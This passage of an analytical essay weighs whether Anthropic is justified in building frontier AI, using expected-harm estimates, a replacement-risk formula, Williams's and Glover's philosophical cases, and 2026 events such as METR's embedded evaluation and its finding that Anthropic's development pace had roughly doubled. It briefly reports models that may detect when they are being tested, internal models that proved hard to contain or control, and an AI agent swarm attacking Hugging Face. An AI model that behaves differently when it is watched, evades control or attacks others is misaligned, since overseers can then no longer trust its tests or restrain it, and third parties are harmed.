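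Amodei accepts much of the case for delay. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He believes today's models are good enough to learn from, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Bostrom gives a similar reason for pausing late, but he would pause after superintelligence exists, while Amodei wants the extra time before models reach critical levels of capability.

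This considerably weakens the reply that AI's benefits justify its risks. A cure for cancer is a good reason to build AI at some point, but it justifies building at the present speed only if more people would die waiting for the cure than going slower would save from AI. By Amodei's own account of what an extra year or two could do, going slower would save more people than would die waiting.

However, the delay has to make AI safer, and Bostrom lists many ways a pause could fail to do so. It might come too early and exhaust public patience, or move the work to less careful developers and secret military programs. Chips and algorithms might keep improving, so that AI advances in one dangerous leap when the pause ends. He also fears that a short pause could become permanent. These are objections to badly designed pauses, and he thinks a leading developer would avoid most of them by using part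 of its lead for extra precautions. He adds that any such lead is currently no more than a few months.

### Acting on a number nobody can check

Every calculation so far has started from a probability that nobody can verify, but the objection is less sensitive to errors in that probability than one might expect. If Hubinger's estimate is a hundred times too high, the expected number of deaths is still 8.3 million, which would be an extraordinary toll for any other product.

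But the same reasoning can be pushed too far. If the stakes are large enough, even a made-up probability of one in a trillion can produce an alarming result. Optimists can do this as well. A 3 percent chance of living 1,400 years is worth 42 expected years, more than the average person has left, and nobody can verify the 3 percent either. When the danger and the possible benefit are both enormous and the probabilities are guesses, the result depends mostly on who made the guesses.

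One response is to look for choices that are good across a wide range of risk estimates. If a year of research halved the risk, waiting that year would save lives as long as the starting risk was above about 1.5 percent. Amodei and a skeptic with a much lower estimate, but one still above that threshold, could both support waiting without settling whose estimate is right. They would still have to agree that the research would halve the risk, which is also a guess, but about something nearer and easier to observe than a catastrophe.

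Aviation regulators deal with uncertainty by putting the burden of proof on the manufacturer, which must provide convincing evidence that a catastrophic failure won't happen in the life of the fleet. If the same rule applied to superintelligence, no company could build it now, since Hubinger has written that Anthropic has no plan for aligning it. Bostrom would object that a dying patient can't wait for a surgeon who meets airline standards. That is true of a patient with weeks to live, but most people alive today have decades, so they have time to ask for better evidence first.

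Bostrom's own answer is to rely less on a single estimate and more on tests. In one of his models, nobody knows at first whether a new system's risk is 1 percent, 99 percent or something in between. Researchers test it again each time they cut the risk by a fifth, and the chance of failing a test equals the system's true risk. They launch sooner after repeated passes and keep working after failures. Such tests can't reliably distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one, but they can identify a system with a very high risk. He adds that testing is worthwhile only if the people in charge let the results change their decision. The tests also have to predict how a system behaves when it isn't being tested, and Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its models may be able to detect when they are being tested.

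## The reply that other developers would be more dangerous

Anthropic's main defense could succeed even if AI's benefits were too small to justify its risks. Carlsmith (2025), who was about to join the company to work on Claude's constitution, argued in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, Going to Anthropic* that the benefits of superintelligence currently don't justify the risks, whoever builds it. The only viable justification he saw for trying to build it was that somebody else would do so anyway.

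If Anthropic closed and a more reckless company took over its work, the total risk of catastrophe, which Amodei puts at 10 to 25 percent, would rise. On this defense, Anthropic is responsible only for its marginal risk, meaning the difference its own work makes to that total.

### How Anthropic makes the case

*Core views on AI safety*, from March 2023, was Anthropic's first full defense of its own existence, but it hardly mentions the argument that other developers would take the company's place. It argues instead that good safety research requires the most capable models. Some of the worst dangers might appear only in systems close to human ability, and some safety methods, such as having AI systems debate each other, work only on large models. If future models are very dangerous, researchers will probably need large models to prove it. Renting a rival's model isn't enough, because researchers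 have to train models and examine their inner workings.

That argument would apply even if every rival were just as careful as Anthropic. The claim that other developers would take Anthropic's place is only implied, in a warning that "competitive races" might lead companies or countries to release AI that nobody should trust. If such a race was coming anyway, it might be better to have a careful company in it.

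Anthropic saw that its plan could backfire. It wrote that safety research must not speed up the release of dangerous technology, but that too much caution would leave careful researchers studying outdated systems. It generally didn't publish its work on making models more capable. It trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022, used it for safety research, and began offering it to the public only after the best public models had nearly caught up.

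Matuschak was unpersuaded. In *Anthropic - Core Views on AI Safety*, his notes on the essay, he complained that Anthropic hadn't discussed how its actions would affect other companies or why they would take any notice of its safety research.

Amodei's answer is what he calls the race to the top. In his November 2026 essay, he describes three ways a careful company can improve its rivals. Rivals can adopt the safety techniques it publishes, its good practices attract talented people, so rivals have to match them, and its published analyses of risk help the public oversee the whole industry. He asks people who accept a job at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which practice led them to choose Anthropic. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in that practice.

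He adds that the race to the top is supposed to work by example, not by rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, and that it works better the closer Anthropic is to the lead.

Amodei wrote in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that not building AI deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". Humanity loses the benefits if nobody builds AI, and authoritarian powers take the lead if they build it and democracies don't.

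If only Anthropic stopped, OpenAI and Google would still be building AI, so most of the benefits would still arrive and American companies would probably still be ahead of China's. Amodei's point is a good reason for democracies not to abandon AI on their own. To defend Anthropic in particular, he has to show that the world is safer with Anthropic than with the company that would take its place, most likely another American one.

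### The replacement formula

Four quantities determine whether that is true:

- *a* is the risk that Anthropic's own systems add.
- *s* is the risk it adds by speeding up the race.
- *r* is the risk from the developer that would fill its place, including that developer's own effect on the race.
- *q* is the chance that somebody fills the place.

The first three are in percentage points of total risk. With Anthropic, the world bears a + s. Without it, the world bears r if there is a replacement and nothing extra if there isn't, which averages q × r. The difference is Anthropic's marginal risk:

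net change = a + s − q × r

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a is 4, s is 1 and r is 6. If q is 0.9, the net change is 5 − 5.4 = −0.4, so the company makes the world slightly safer. If q is 0.7, the net change is 5 − 4.2 = +0.8, so the company makes the world more dangerous. The net change is zero when q is 5/6, about 83 percent.

In general, Anthropic lowers the risk only if q is greater than (a + s) / r. Building safer systems than its replacement would is therefore not enough. In the example, Anthropic's systems are a third safer, but speeding up the race cancels half of that advantage. If s were 2, Anthropic couldn't lower the risk even if another developer were certain to replace it.

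This leaves out the race to the top. Let i be the amount by which Anthropic reduces the total risk through its influence on rivals and on the law:

net change = a + s − i − q × r

If its influence does more harm than good, i is negative. The table gives the net change in percentage points, with a, s and r as before.

| Chance of replacement (q) | Harmful influence (i = −1) | No influence (i = 0) | Helpful influence (i = 1) |
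|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | +3.0 | +2.0 | +1.0 |
| 70% | +1.8 | +0.8 | −0.2 |
| 90% | +0.6 | −0.4 | −1.4 |
| 100% | 0 | −1.0 | −2.0 |

One point of helpful influence lowers the break-even chance of replacement from 83 to 67 percent. With one point of harmful influence, Anthropic at best makes no difference to the world's safety.

### Would anyone fill the place?

The value of q depends on whether we imagine that Anthropic had never existed or that it stopped today. Amodei compares the world with one in which the company never existed. When Anthropic started in 2021, its founders included people who had led the training of GPT-3 at OpenAI, and few others could have done the same. If they hadn't founded it, the world might have had one fewer frontier developer for several years.

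If Anthropic closed now, much of its business would probably go to rivals, because its customers would still want AI, its engineers would get offers within days, and its suppliers would sell the computing power to somebody else. So q is likely to be higher for closing today than for never having started. Anthropic may have been wrong to enter the race and still be right to stay in it, although a company that benefits from its own mistake deserves less credit for the result.

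Carlsmith feels worse about the present AI landscape when he imagines it without Anthropic. But he warns that anyone imagining this should also consider what the company's staff would be doing instead. Some might have stayed at OpenAI and made it more careful or faster, and others might have gone to work for a government or a nonprofit. The formula has no term for these alternatives, which could change the answer in either direction.

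### Are the rivals less careful?

In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which has since condemned Anthropic as reckless, had a panel of experts grade seven developers on safety. Anthropic got the best grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI with a C and Google DeepMind with a C−, while two Chinese companies failed. This favors Anthropic, but the comparison is old by AI standards, and the panel graded policies and disclosures rather than the chance of a catastrophe.

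The industry's worst known incident, the attack on Hugging Face, involved OpenAI's models, not Anthropic's. Amodei acknowledges that similar but less severe incidents have happened at Anthropic. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) thinks that Anthropic has avoided anything as bad partly by luck, and that competition makes every frontier developer spend too little on safety. The difference in severity may mean that Anthropic is the safer developer, but incidents over a short period are not enough to be sure.

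Shaya Zarkesh, who led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic and left in the summer of 2026, became less sure that other developers would be more dangerous as he talked to more people outside the company. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026), he writes that competitors have come to share many of Anthropic's concerns. He was impressed when OpenAI published its models' perplexity losses, which measure how well a model predicts text. These figures are among a company's most closely guarded secrets because they reveal how quickly its basic models are improving. OpenAI published them with no assurance that others would do the same, and Zarkesh calls this a "true olive branch" toward an agreement to slow down.

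He also notes that OpenAI may think a speed limit based on that measure would suit it. Still, the disclosure is some evidence that OpenAI cares about more than winning. If OpenAI would replace Anthropic, r may be only a little higher than a, and the formula then counts against Anthropic unless s is tiny or Anthropic's influence is good. The defense would be much stronger if the replacement had little interest in safety, but nobody knows what kind of developer it would be.

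### Has Anthropic sped up the race?

Anthropic kept the first Claude off the market in 2022 and so gave up a chance to release a popular chatbot before ChatGPT, which appeared that November. This sacrifice suggests that s was small at first.

It has probably grown since. According to Zarkesh, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to work on making models more capable at all, then decided to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually came to think it desirable to push toward recursive self-improvement. He believes that the company has "significantly accelerated the AI race" by advancing the frontier itself, by putting pressure on OpenAI and Google to concentrate on self-improvement, and by helping Chinese developers, who can train their own models on Claude's answers, a technique called distillation.

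Distillation complicates Anthropic's aim of keeping AI out of authoritarian hands. When American models improve, Chinese developers have better models to copy, and the copying may shorten the lead that Amodei wants to protect.

Zarkesh worked at Anthropic, so he knew its strategy well, but he was less able to know what its rivals would have done without Anthropic. Release dates can't settle this. If Google launches a model a week after Anthropic does, Google must have trained it earlier, so Anthropic could have sped up the launch but hardly the training. Internal records showing that a rival moved money or researchers because of something Anthropic did would be better evidence. Without such records, the best evidence is Amodei's admission that being ahead speeds up the field. He says the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, which would have kept s lower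 than it might have been.

### Have rivals copied its precautions?

In the 2023 essay, Anthropic promised to commit publicly to developing models beyond a certain capability level only if it could meet safety standards. That September it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which called for stricter safeguards as models became more dangerous. OpenAI published a comparable framework in December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024.

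Amodei's theory predicts this pattern. But the British government had asked several developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, so Anthropic doesn't deserve all the credit. Writing a framework also costs little compared with holding back a profitable model, and a rival may copy the framework without being as cautious. Carlsmith, who thinks Anthropic does more good than harm, is wary of counting on it to take steps that would seriously damage its business.

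More recently, Anthropic committed to hosting embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access like an employee's. Amodei points out that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence then called for similar steps across the industry. Zarkesh credits the company with setting important precedents on safety and transparency, publishing useful research and working with politicians on regulation.

Anthropic's influence can also make things worse. Zarkesh thinks the company's "dogmatic and hawkish views" of its competitors and of China have held back national and international cooperation. If one good agreement could do more than many copied policies, obstructing it might cancel out everything else Anthropic has contributed. Anthropic has also, he notes, dropped its commitment to pause on its own under certain conditions, and rivals can copy that change too.

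So it is unclear whether Anthropic has raised or lowered the overall risk. The race to the top has probably done some good, but nobody has shown that this outweighs the harm from speeding up AI development, and nearly all the testimony comes from current or former Anthropic employees.

### An argument every developer can use

OpenAI could use the same formula with Anthropic as the dangerous replacement, and a Chinese company could use it with the Americans. Yoshua Bengio (2026), one of the founders of modern AI, writes in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* that each American company reasons this way, thinking it must get there first because only it will use the technology morally. He rejects this claim and the argument that America must reach recursive self-improvement before China. He thinks no company and neither country is prepared to build AI safely.

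Suppose five developers all have the numbers from the example, so each adds 5 points of risk and the total is 25. If one quits and there is a 90 percent chance of a replacement that adds 6 points, the total rises to 25.4 on average. If all five quit and a treaty prevents anyone from replacing them, the total falls to zero. Each company is therefore right that quitting alone would slightly increase the risk, even though the five together impose all 25 points.

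Some of these companies must also be wrong about one another, since Anthropic and OpenAI can't each be the safer of the two. An argument that leads every company to build, including those that are wrong about being safer, is a poor rule for an industry, even if it is true of one company.

Carlsmith answers a version of this objection that draws on decision theory. Some decision theorists think a person should choose as though choosing for everyone who reasons the same way. On that view, Anthropic should drop out, because it would want every developer to do so. Carlsmith replies that some developers intend to continue whatever anyone else does. Their choices don't follow the same reasoning as Anthropic's, so its restraint wouldn't bring about theirs.

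Carlsmith's reply is a convincing reason not to quit alone, but it doesn't excuse failing to seek an agreement, and he doesn't treat it as an excuse. He wants Anthropic to be ready to support enforceable limits that would keep everyone from building superintelligence until people understand far better how to do it safely.

Developers can influence the chance that others would replace them. A company that campaigns effectively for a binding limit on all developers lowers this chance, q, and so weakens the justification for its own work. Someone who sincerely believed the replacement argument would welcome that result. Whether Anthropic has tried hard enough to bring about such a limit depends on its conduct in 2026.

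### George's job at the weapons laboratory

Philosophers have argued for half a century about whether "someone else would do it" is an excuse. The most famous case comes from Bernard Williams's critique in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), which he wrote with J. J. C. Smart. George, a chemist with small children and poor health, can't find work. An older colleague offers to get him a job in a laboratory studying chemical and biological warfare. George opposes such weapons. The colleague tells him that if he refuses, the job will go to a man who has no such scruples and will probably pursue the research with more enthusiasm.

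In the formula, q is nearly 1 and r is greater than a, so George would make the world a little safer by accepting. Utilitarians, who judge an act by its results, should tell him to take the job. Williams thought this was the wrong answer. On the utilitarian view, George is as responsible for what the other man would do if he refused as for what he himself would do if he accepted. Williams called this negative responsibility, and objected that it gives no special weight to whether an action is our own. He also thought it an attack on George's integrity to expect him to set aside his deepest convictions whenever doing so would produce better results.

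The appeal to integrity is weaker against Anthropic than in George's case. George hates the work, while Anthropic's founders wanted to build AI and believed they could do it well, so building it doesn't betray their convictions. Integrity is a better reason for an employee like Jacob Coxon to resign than for the company to close. But the objection to negative responsibility still counts against Anthropic. If Claude caused a catastrophe, Anthropic would have caused it, and it couldn't transfer that responsibility to a competitor who might have done worse.

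George's choice is also easier to defend than Anthropic's because the laboratory would exist and employ somebody whatever he decided, so he wouldn't start an arms race by taking the job. Anthropic's founders created a new laboratory, which the older ones then had to compete with.

Jonathan Glover took the other side in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (1975). He thought the excuse very hard to reject for anyone who judges acts by their consequences, though most people don't take it seriously when a weapons scientist offers it. *Making No Difference* (2021), Pomona College's lecture notes on the paper, summarizes his view as the claim that an act isn't wrong if it truly makes no difference. But much of Glover's paper is about how easily people overlook the differences their acts do make.

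In one of Glover's examples, 100 hungry bandits raid a village where 100 people are each about to eat a plate of 100 beans. Each bandit takes one bean from every plate. No villager could notice any one bandit's theft, yet they all end up with no lunch. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm, or one whole lunch. AI companies can make the same mistake about speed. If ten of them each bring powerful AI forward by five weeks, each can call its own effect negligible, but the world loses nearly a year of safety research.

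Glover's principle doesn't refute the claim that someone else would do the same harm, if that claim is true. If another bandit was waiting to take the same beans, the villagers would have gone hungry anyway. But Glover also worried that such cases could involve what he called spirals, in which one person's act influences what others do next. A voter who deserts a losing party makes it look more hopeless, so more voters desert it. Similarly, a company that left the AI race might persuade governments or rivals that the danger was real.

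Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, considered this possibility in an interview that a reader quoted beneath Carlsmith's essay. Speaking only for himself, he said he would be willing to stop if an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. In less clear cases, his decision would depend on what stopping could achieve. Announcing a stop might create the political will for serious regulation, or people might laugh at the "crazy safety doomers" and carry on. If the announcement is at all likely to create that political will, a formula that counts only the replacement developer's systems underestimates the good that stopping could do.

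Glover also discussed what he called the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist. On this principle, a person may refuse to be the one through whom a wrong comes into the world, even if the refusal prevents nothing. He didn't accept it as a basic rule, but he thought that independent acts "help to create a climate where social pressures are less". Coxon's resignation is a good example, because it removed one researcher, whom Anthropic could easily replace, but led several of his colleagues to say publicly how worried they were.

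Accepting the excuse too widely is also dangerous, because people who learn that an act is harmless if someone else would have done it will start telling themselves that someone else would have, even when that isn't true. Glover's notion of an esoteric morality would avoid this by letting only a few people know the principle. Anthropic has instead published its reasoning, which is more honest but lets any ambitious founder use the same argument.

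### The danger that remains

Even if Anthropic lowers the total risk, it may still have no right to impose the danger that its own systems create. A captive is safer when a sober driver takes the wheel from a drunk kidnapper, but she still hasn't agreed to the trip.

Williams's second example is more favorable to the company. Jim, an explorer, comes across a captain who is about to shoot 20 villagers. The captain offers to free 19 of them if Jim shoots one himself. Williams thought that Jim should probably do it. But Jim has something close to the villagers' permission, because they understand the offer and beg him to accept it, while nobody has made a similar plea for Anthropic to build superintelligence.

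A defender can answer that people would choose Anthropic over a more reckless company. They probably would if those were the only two options, but most Americans want AI development to be slower. Similarly, a captive might prefer a sober driver to a drunk one but would most like to go home. The public's preference for a safer developer is a reason for Anthropic to build AI, but Anthropic should also work toward conditions that would allow development to slow down.

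Those who think of rights as strict limits go further. Robert Nozick held that nobody may violate a right to prevent someone else from violating more rights. On his view, a developer couldn't justify endangering people without their permission by pointing out that a competitor would endanger them more. This is very demanding, because people would then face the greater danger, as the villagers would if Jim walked away, so that Anthropic could avoid wronging them.

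Carlsmith believes that Anthropic is probably good for the world, though he is "less sure than I'd like to be". He also sees a double-digit percentage chance that technology like Anthropic's destroys humanity's entire future, and a serious chance that Anthropic itself plays an important part in that. He thinks that "no private company should be in a position to impose this kind of risk", and writes that in a wiser and better-coordinated world, nobody would allow the company to pursue superintelligence with today's knowledge.

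These beliefs are consistent because the first compares Anthropic with its likely replacement, while the others are about whether anyone should have such power. He concludes that the company must be extremely vigilant about its marginal risk, and that a time may come when it should leave the race and work only on advocacy or on research that it gives away. He wishes he were more confident that it would do so despite the commercial pressure.

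If the numbers support it, the replacement argument therefore answers much of the objection from expected harm. A good part of the objection from consent remains, because the public would face a smaller risk than it otherwise would but have no more say over that risk.

### The company as its own judge

Most of the people who estimate these numbers have a stake in the answer. In the invented example, with q at 90 percent, Anthropic lowers the risk by 0.4 points if r is 6 but raises it by 0.05 points if r is 5.5. An executive who overestimates his rivals' danger by less than a tenth can therefore believe his company reduces the risk when it increases it, and few people judge their competitors that accurately.

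Zarkesh explains how the error could arise without dishonesty. Anthropic justifies pushing the frontier largely by its distrust of anyone else who might lead. The more charitably it views OpenAI, the harder its own speed is to defend, so it has an incentive to stay pessimistic. He adds that this happens to individuals too. People who see themselves as altruists find it extremely uncomfortable to consider that their work may be doing harm, and he didn't see how far his own reasoning had served his wishes until he left. Coxon had noticed a similar tendency among his colleagues.

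Matuschak had raised the problem in response to the 2023 essay, which doesn't discuss the incentives of Anthropic's founders, funders or employees. He expected all of them to face enormous pressure to speed up, and thought a company claiming it would resist that pressure owed readers an extended explanation. The pressure has grown since then because the company has sold shares to the public.

A biased person can still be right. Anthropic's staff know things about frontier models that outsiders don't, and Carlsmith formed his favorable opinion before he worked there, though he was about to take the job. But the bias affects how much weight the company's assurance should carry. A pharmaceutical company may be correct that its drug is safer than a competitor's, but regulators still ask someone else to run the comparison. Evaluators with equal access to several AI companies could make part of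 this comparison for AI by examining each company's safeguards and incidents. They would learn more about a and r than about q, which nobody can determine by inspection.

### Bengio's appeal to the staff

Bengio addressed his October 2026 letter to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. If they truly put safety first, he wrote, it was time to leave the frontier companies. He admitted that he too had fallen into motivated reasoning, telling himself for years that catastrophic risks were remote and that others would fix them in time. He changed his mind after ChatGPT came out.

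He doesn't condemn those who stay, and he grants that they have far more information and resources than the public. He objects that safety work inside the companies isn't slowing the race enough, because it sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He also writes that no risk of catastrophe is acceptable. Taken literally, that standard can't guide a choice between two dangerous options, since every option now available carries some risk.

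The replacement argument also applies to employees. If one worried researcher leaves Anthropic, the company will hire another, who may be less worried, and its models will come out no later and perhaps be slightly less safe. Carlsmith thinks someone who joins a harmful organization should normally expect to add to the harm. But he allows exceptions, and believes some safety researchers are right to work at companies he considers worse than Anthropic.

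However, Bengio is asking a whole group to leave, which makes replacement harder. The people best qualified to replace a safety researcher are other safety researchers, and his letter addresses them too. If many of them left, a company known for safety would lose part of its appeal to recruits and customers. Their departure would also weaken the race to the top, since rivals copy Anthropic's practices partly to compete for those recruits.

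They would also need somewhere to go. Bengio recommends nonprofits such as LawZero, which he founded in 2025 to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany have just committed more than $200 million to it. Bengio also has an interest in the answer, since he is recruiting for his own organization, although LawZero has no shareholders. Joe Benton had already left Anthropic's safety team for METR, an outside evaluator. Unless a law requires access, METR can examine a company's work only as far as the company allows.

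## Anthropic's calls for a slowdown and its own pace

Outsiders can observe much of what Anthropic does, though nobody can observe what would happen if another developer took its place. Even if the replacement argument excuses Anthropic from stopping alone, a worried company could still slow down where it would lose little of its lead, press for limits that also bind its rivals, keep its promises about dangerous models, and tell the public truthfully how fast it is going.

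### The September plan

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12, 2026, four days after Jacob Coxon resigned. He argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He used "pacing" to mean continuing to train models but increasing their capabilities more slowly, so that companies have time to align and safeguard each model and outsiders have time to confirm that they have done so.

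Amodei proposed three steps. First, frontier developers would admit embedded evaluators, who check whether a company keeps its safety commitments and report incidents. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. The second requires its competitors' cooperation and, because some forms of coordination are legally difficult, the government's support, while the third is up to governments.

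The step Anthropic took immediately does not by itself slow development, since a company can host evaluators and still go as fast as it likes. Amodei argues for starting there because, in his view, nobody can trust a limit without a way to verify it. Arms treaties need inspectors for the same reason, even though inspections don't themselves reduce the number of missiles.

### What the evaluators may see and publish

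On October 15 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR this access. Six METR employees received company equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) emphasizes that the company can't veto their reports. It can, however, require them to remove sensitive information.

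Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish all the evidence about its safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors. Evaluators can examine the evidence and publish their conclusions. The company adds that they should neither own shares in it nor depend on it financially. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment, although AI companies let it use their models for free.

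The public then has to trust METR instead of Anthropic, which is an improvement only if METR is free to publish findings unfavorable to Anthropic.

### Twice the earlier pace

The first test of Anthropic's calls for a slowdown came on November 5, two weeks before its shares began trading. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that METR had found the company was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier.

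METR had begun this work on August 12, before Amodei's essay. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks on it, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data. METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. Since October 2025, the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

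The figure is uncertain. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered it to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that Anthropic's models are less tuned to such tests than its rivals' are. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so messier work may not have sped up as much. Overall, METR judges that the pace has roughly doubled, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

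It was confident that growth in computing power did not explain the change. Its tentative guess was that AI's own help accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. If the pace has doubled, the pace without that help would be:

1 + (1 − 0.8) × (2 − 1) = 1.2 times the old pace

Most of the acceleration happened before Amodei appealed for a slowdown, and he cited that acceleration as one of his reasons. The report therefore can't show that Anthropic sped up after asking others to slow down, but it does show that Anthropic was among the companies setting the pace that alarmed him.

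Anthropic's public statements are harder to excuse. METR compared the company's published risk report from August with a private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. According to Chan and Huamani, METR also concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

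A similar disagreement followed in November. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold of "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The company meets it when its models improve at twice their fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, thinks it already has (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). The estimate is 1.9, with an interval that extends well to either side of 2, so both readings are defensible. But a warning threshold is most useful if a company treats it as crossed when in doubt.

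Anthropic had no immediate comment for the Associated Press. It responded on December 4, after Liam Byrne, chair of the business committee of Britain's House of Commons, wrote to ask about the report. Replying for the company in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) wrote, "We broadly agree with the report's conclusions", but refused to give the committee the parts that Anthropic had removed. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), those parts included most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative.

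White accepts that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify. She defends them on the grounds that the details could speed up other developers. A company would give this reason whether it feared a race or only wanted to keep its trade secrets.

### Part 2 and the price of waiting

On November 30 Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, with five principles for American law. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets them out:

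1. Companies assess the risks whenever they begin training a frontier model or start using one internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organizations they license, test the models. The government can block a release, and it can also block training or internal use.
3. Every frontier developer admits embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement, with no people involved.
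5. The law moderates how fast AI's capabilities advance across the industry.

For the speed limit, Amodei suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may be used to help improve later ones. In passages quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he also thinks states should be free in most areas to pass stricter laws, and that obeying the rules should not protect a company from lawsuits. A company that wanted regulation as a shield would be unlikely to take either position.

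Anthropic itself adopted a 14-day waiting period, and it moved the start of its next model's training from November to January to improve security and alignment. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated how much time these measures would gain. He works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress. In his model, a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if the company always kept to it, would delay it by about two weeks. Delaying the training run would gain only two or three days because research would continue in the meantime, though he suspects the model slightly underestimates this. All of these estimates are medians with wide uncertainty.

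METR's estimate implies that Anthropic gained about a year on its old schedule between October 2025 and October 2026. Its voluntary steps would give up a few weeks of that gain. Amodei had written in September that a year or two of extra time could greatly reduce the risk, so by his standard the steps are very small. They are easier to defend as practice, because a company that has tried a waiting period can show legislators how one works. Lifland praises the 14-day wait partly for that reason.

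Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that the shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news. Shares move for many reasons, but one would not expect a rise if investors thought Anthropic had given up much of its lead.

### Promises to pause

Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause training if its models' abilities outran its safeguards. The company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026, seven months before Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down.

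Amodei has since made two looser promises. On November 19, when Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq, he pledged to take as long as safety required. Eleven days later he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He is better able to keep such promises than most chief executives, because the founders control just over half the votes and other shareholders can't force them to hurry. But both promises depend on what he and his colleagues believe. He may be as honest as before, but outsiders can no longer tell when he has broken a promise.

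The February decision was one of the complaints behind *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, organized it on November 18 and counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. METR's report is better evidence than the signatures are that Anthropic is racing toward the self-improving AI it warns about, because METR had looked at the company's data.

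On November 24, Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. According to the report, both companies had found in tests that these models were hard to contain or control. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Anthropic answered that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe.

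That answer is correct, and it makes the 14-day wait look short. If a model is too hard to control to be sold, using it to build its successor may be even riskier than selling it. Amodei's second principle would let the government block such internal use, but no law yet gives it that power.

### Karpf on who sets the pace

Dave Karpf, who studies politics and technology at George Washington University, had objected to the whole arrangement in September. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei means what he says but argues that his concern "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", since he was not worried enough to delay selling shares. Karpf adds that all the proposals benefit Anthropic, which can revise them whenever they get in its way.

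Karpf is particularly doubtful about embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that the government puts those supervisors there and can fine the bank. Evaluators without such backing would work beside people with the same skills who earn several times as much, and he expects they would eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. He compares them instead to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before Enron collapsed.

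METR's first report weakens the comparison with Andersen. Enron paid Andersen to audit it, but METR takes no money from Anthropic, and it published an unwelcome finding just before the largest share sale in history. The report's redactions still support Karpf's point about authority, because Anthropic decided which evidence the public could see.

Karpf also accuses Amodei of wanting the industry to regulate itself. That was an exaggeration even in September, when Amodei asked governments to make other companies admit evaluators. Amodei has since written that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". But Karpf's central objection still holds. Even an honest person who profits from going fast is a bad judge of how fast to go, and Amodei and his competitors will keep making that decision until a law passes.

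Voluntary measures may be all there is for some time. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton he expected the Trump administration to veto anything they passed. Another scholar Stanton interviewed thought Republicans might cooperate. If Cohen is right, the wait for binding rules could last until 2029, by which time Amodei expects powerful AI to exist.

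### Why a company might warn and race

Critics often treat Anthropic's speed as proof that it doesn't believe its warnings. But conduct is evidence for an explanation only if that explanation makes the conduct more likely than the alternatives do:

P(explanation | conduct) ∝ P(explanation) × P(conduct | explanation)

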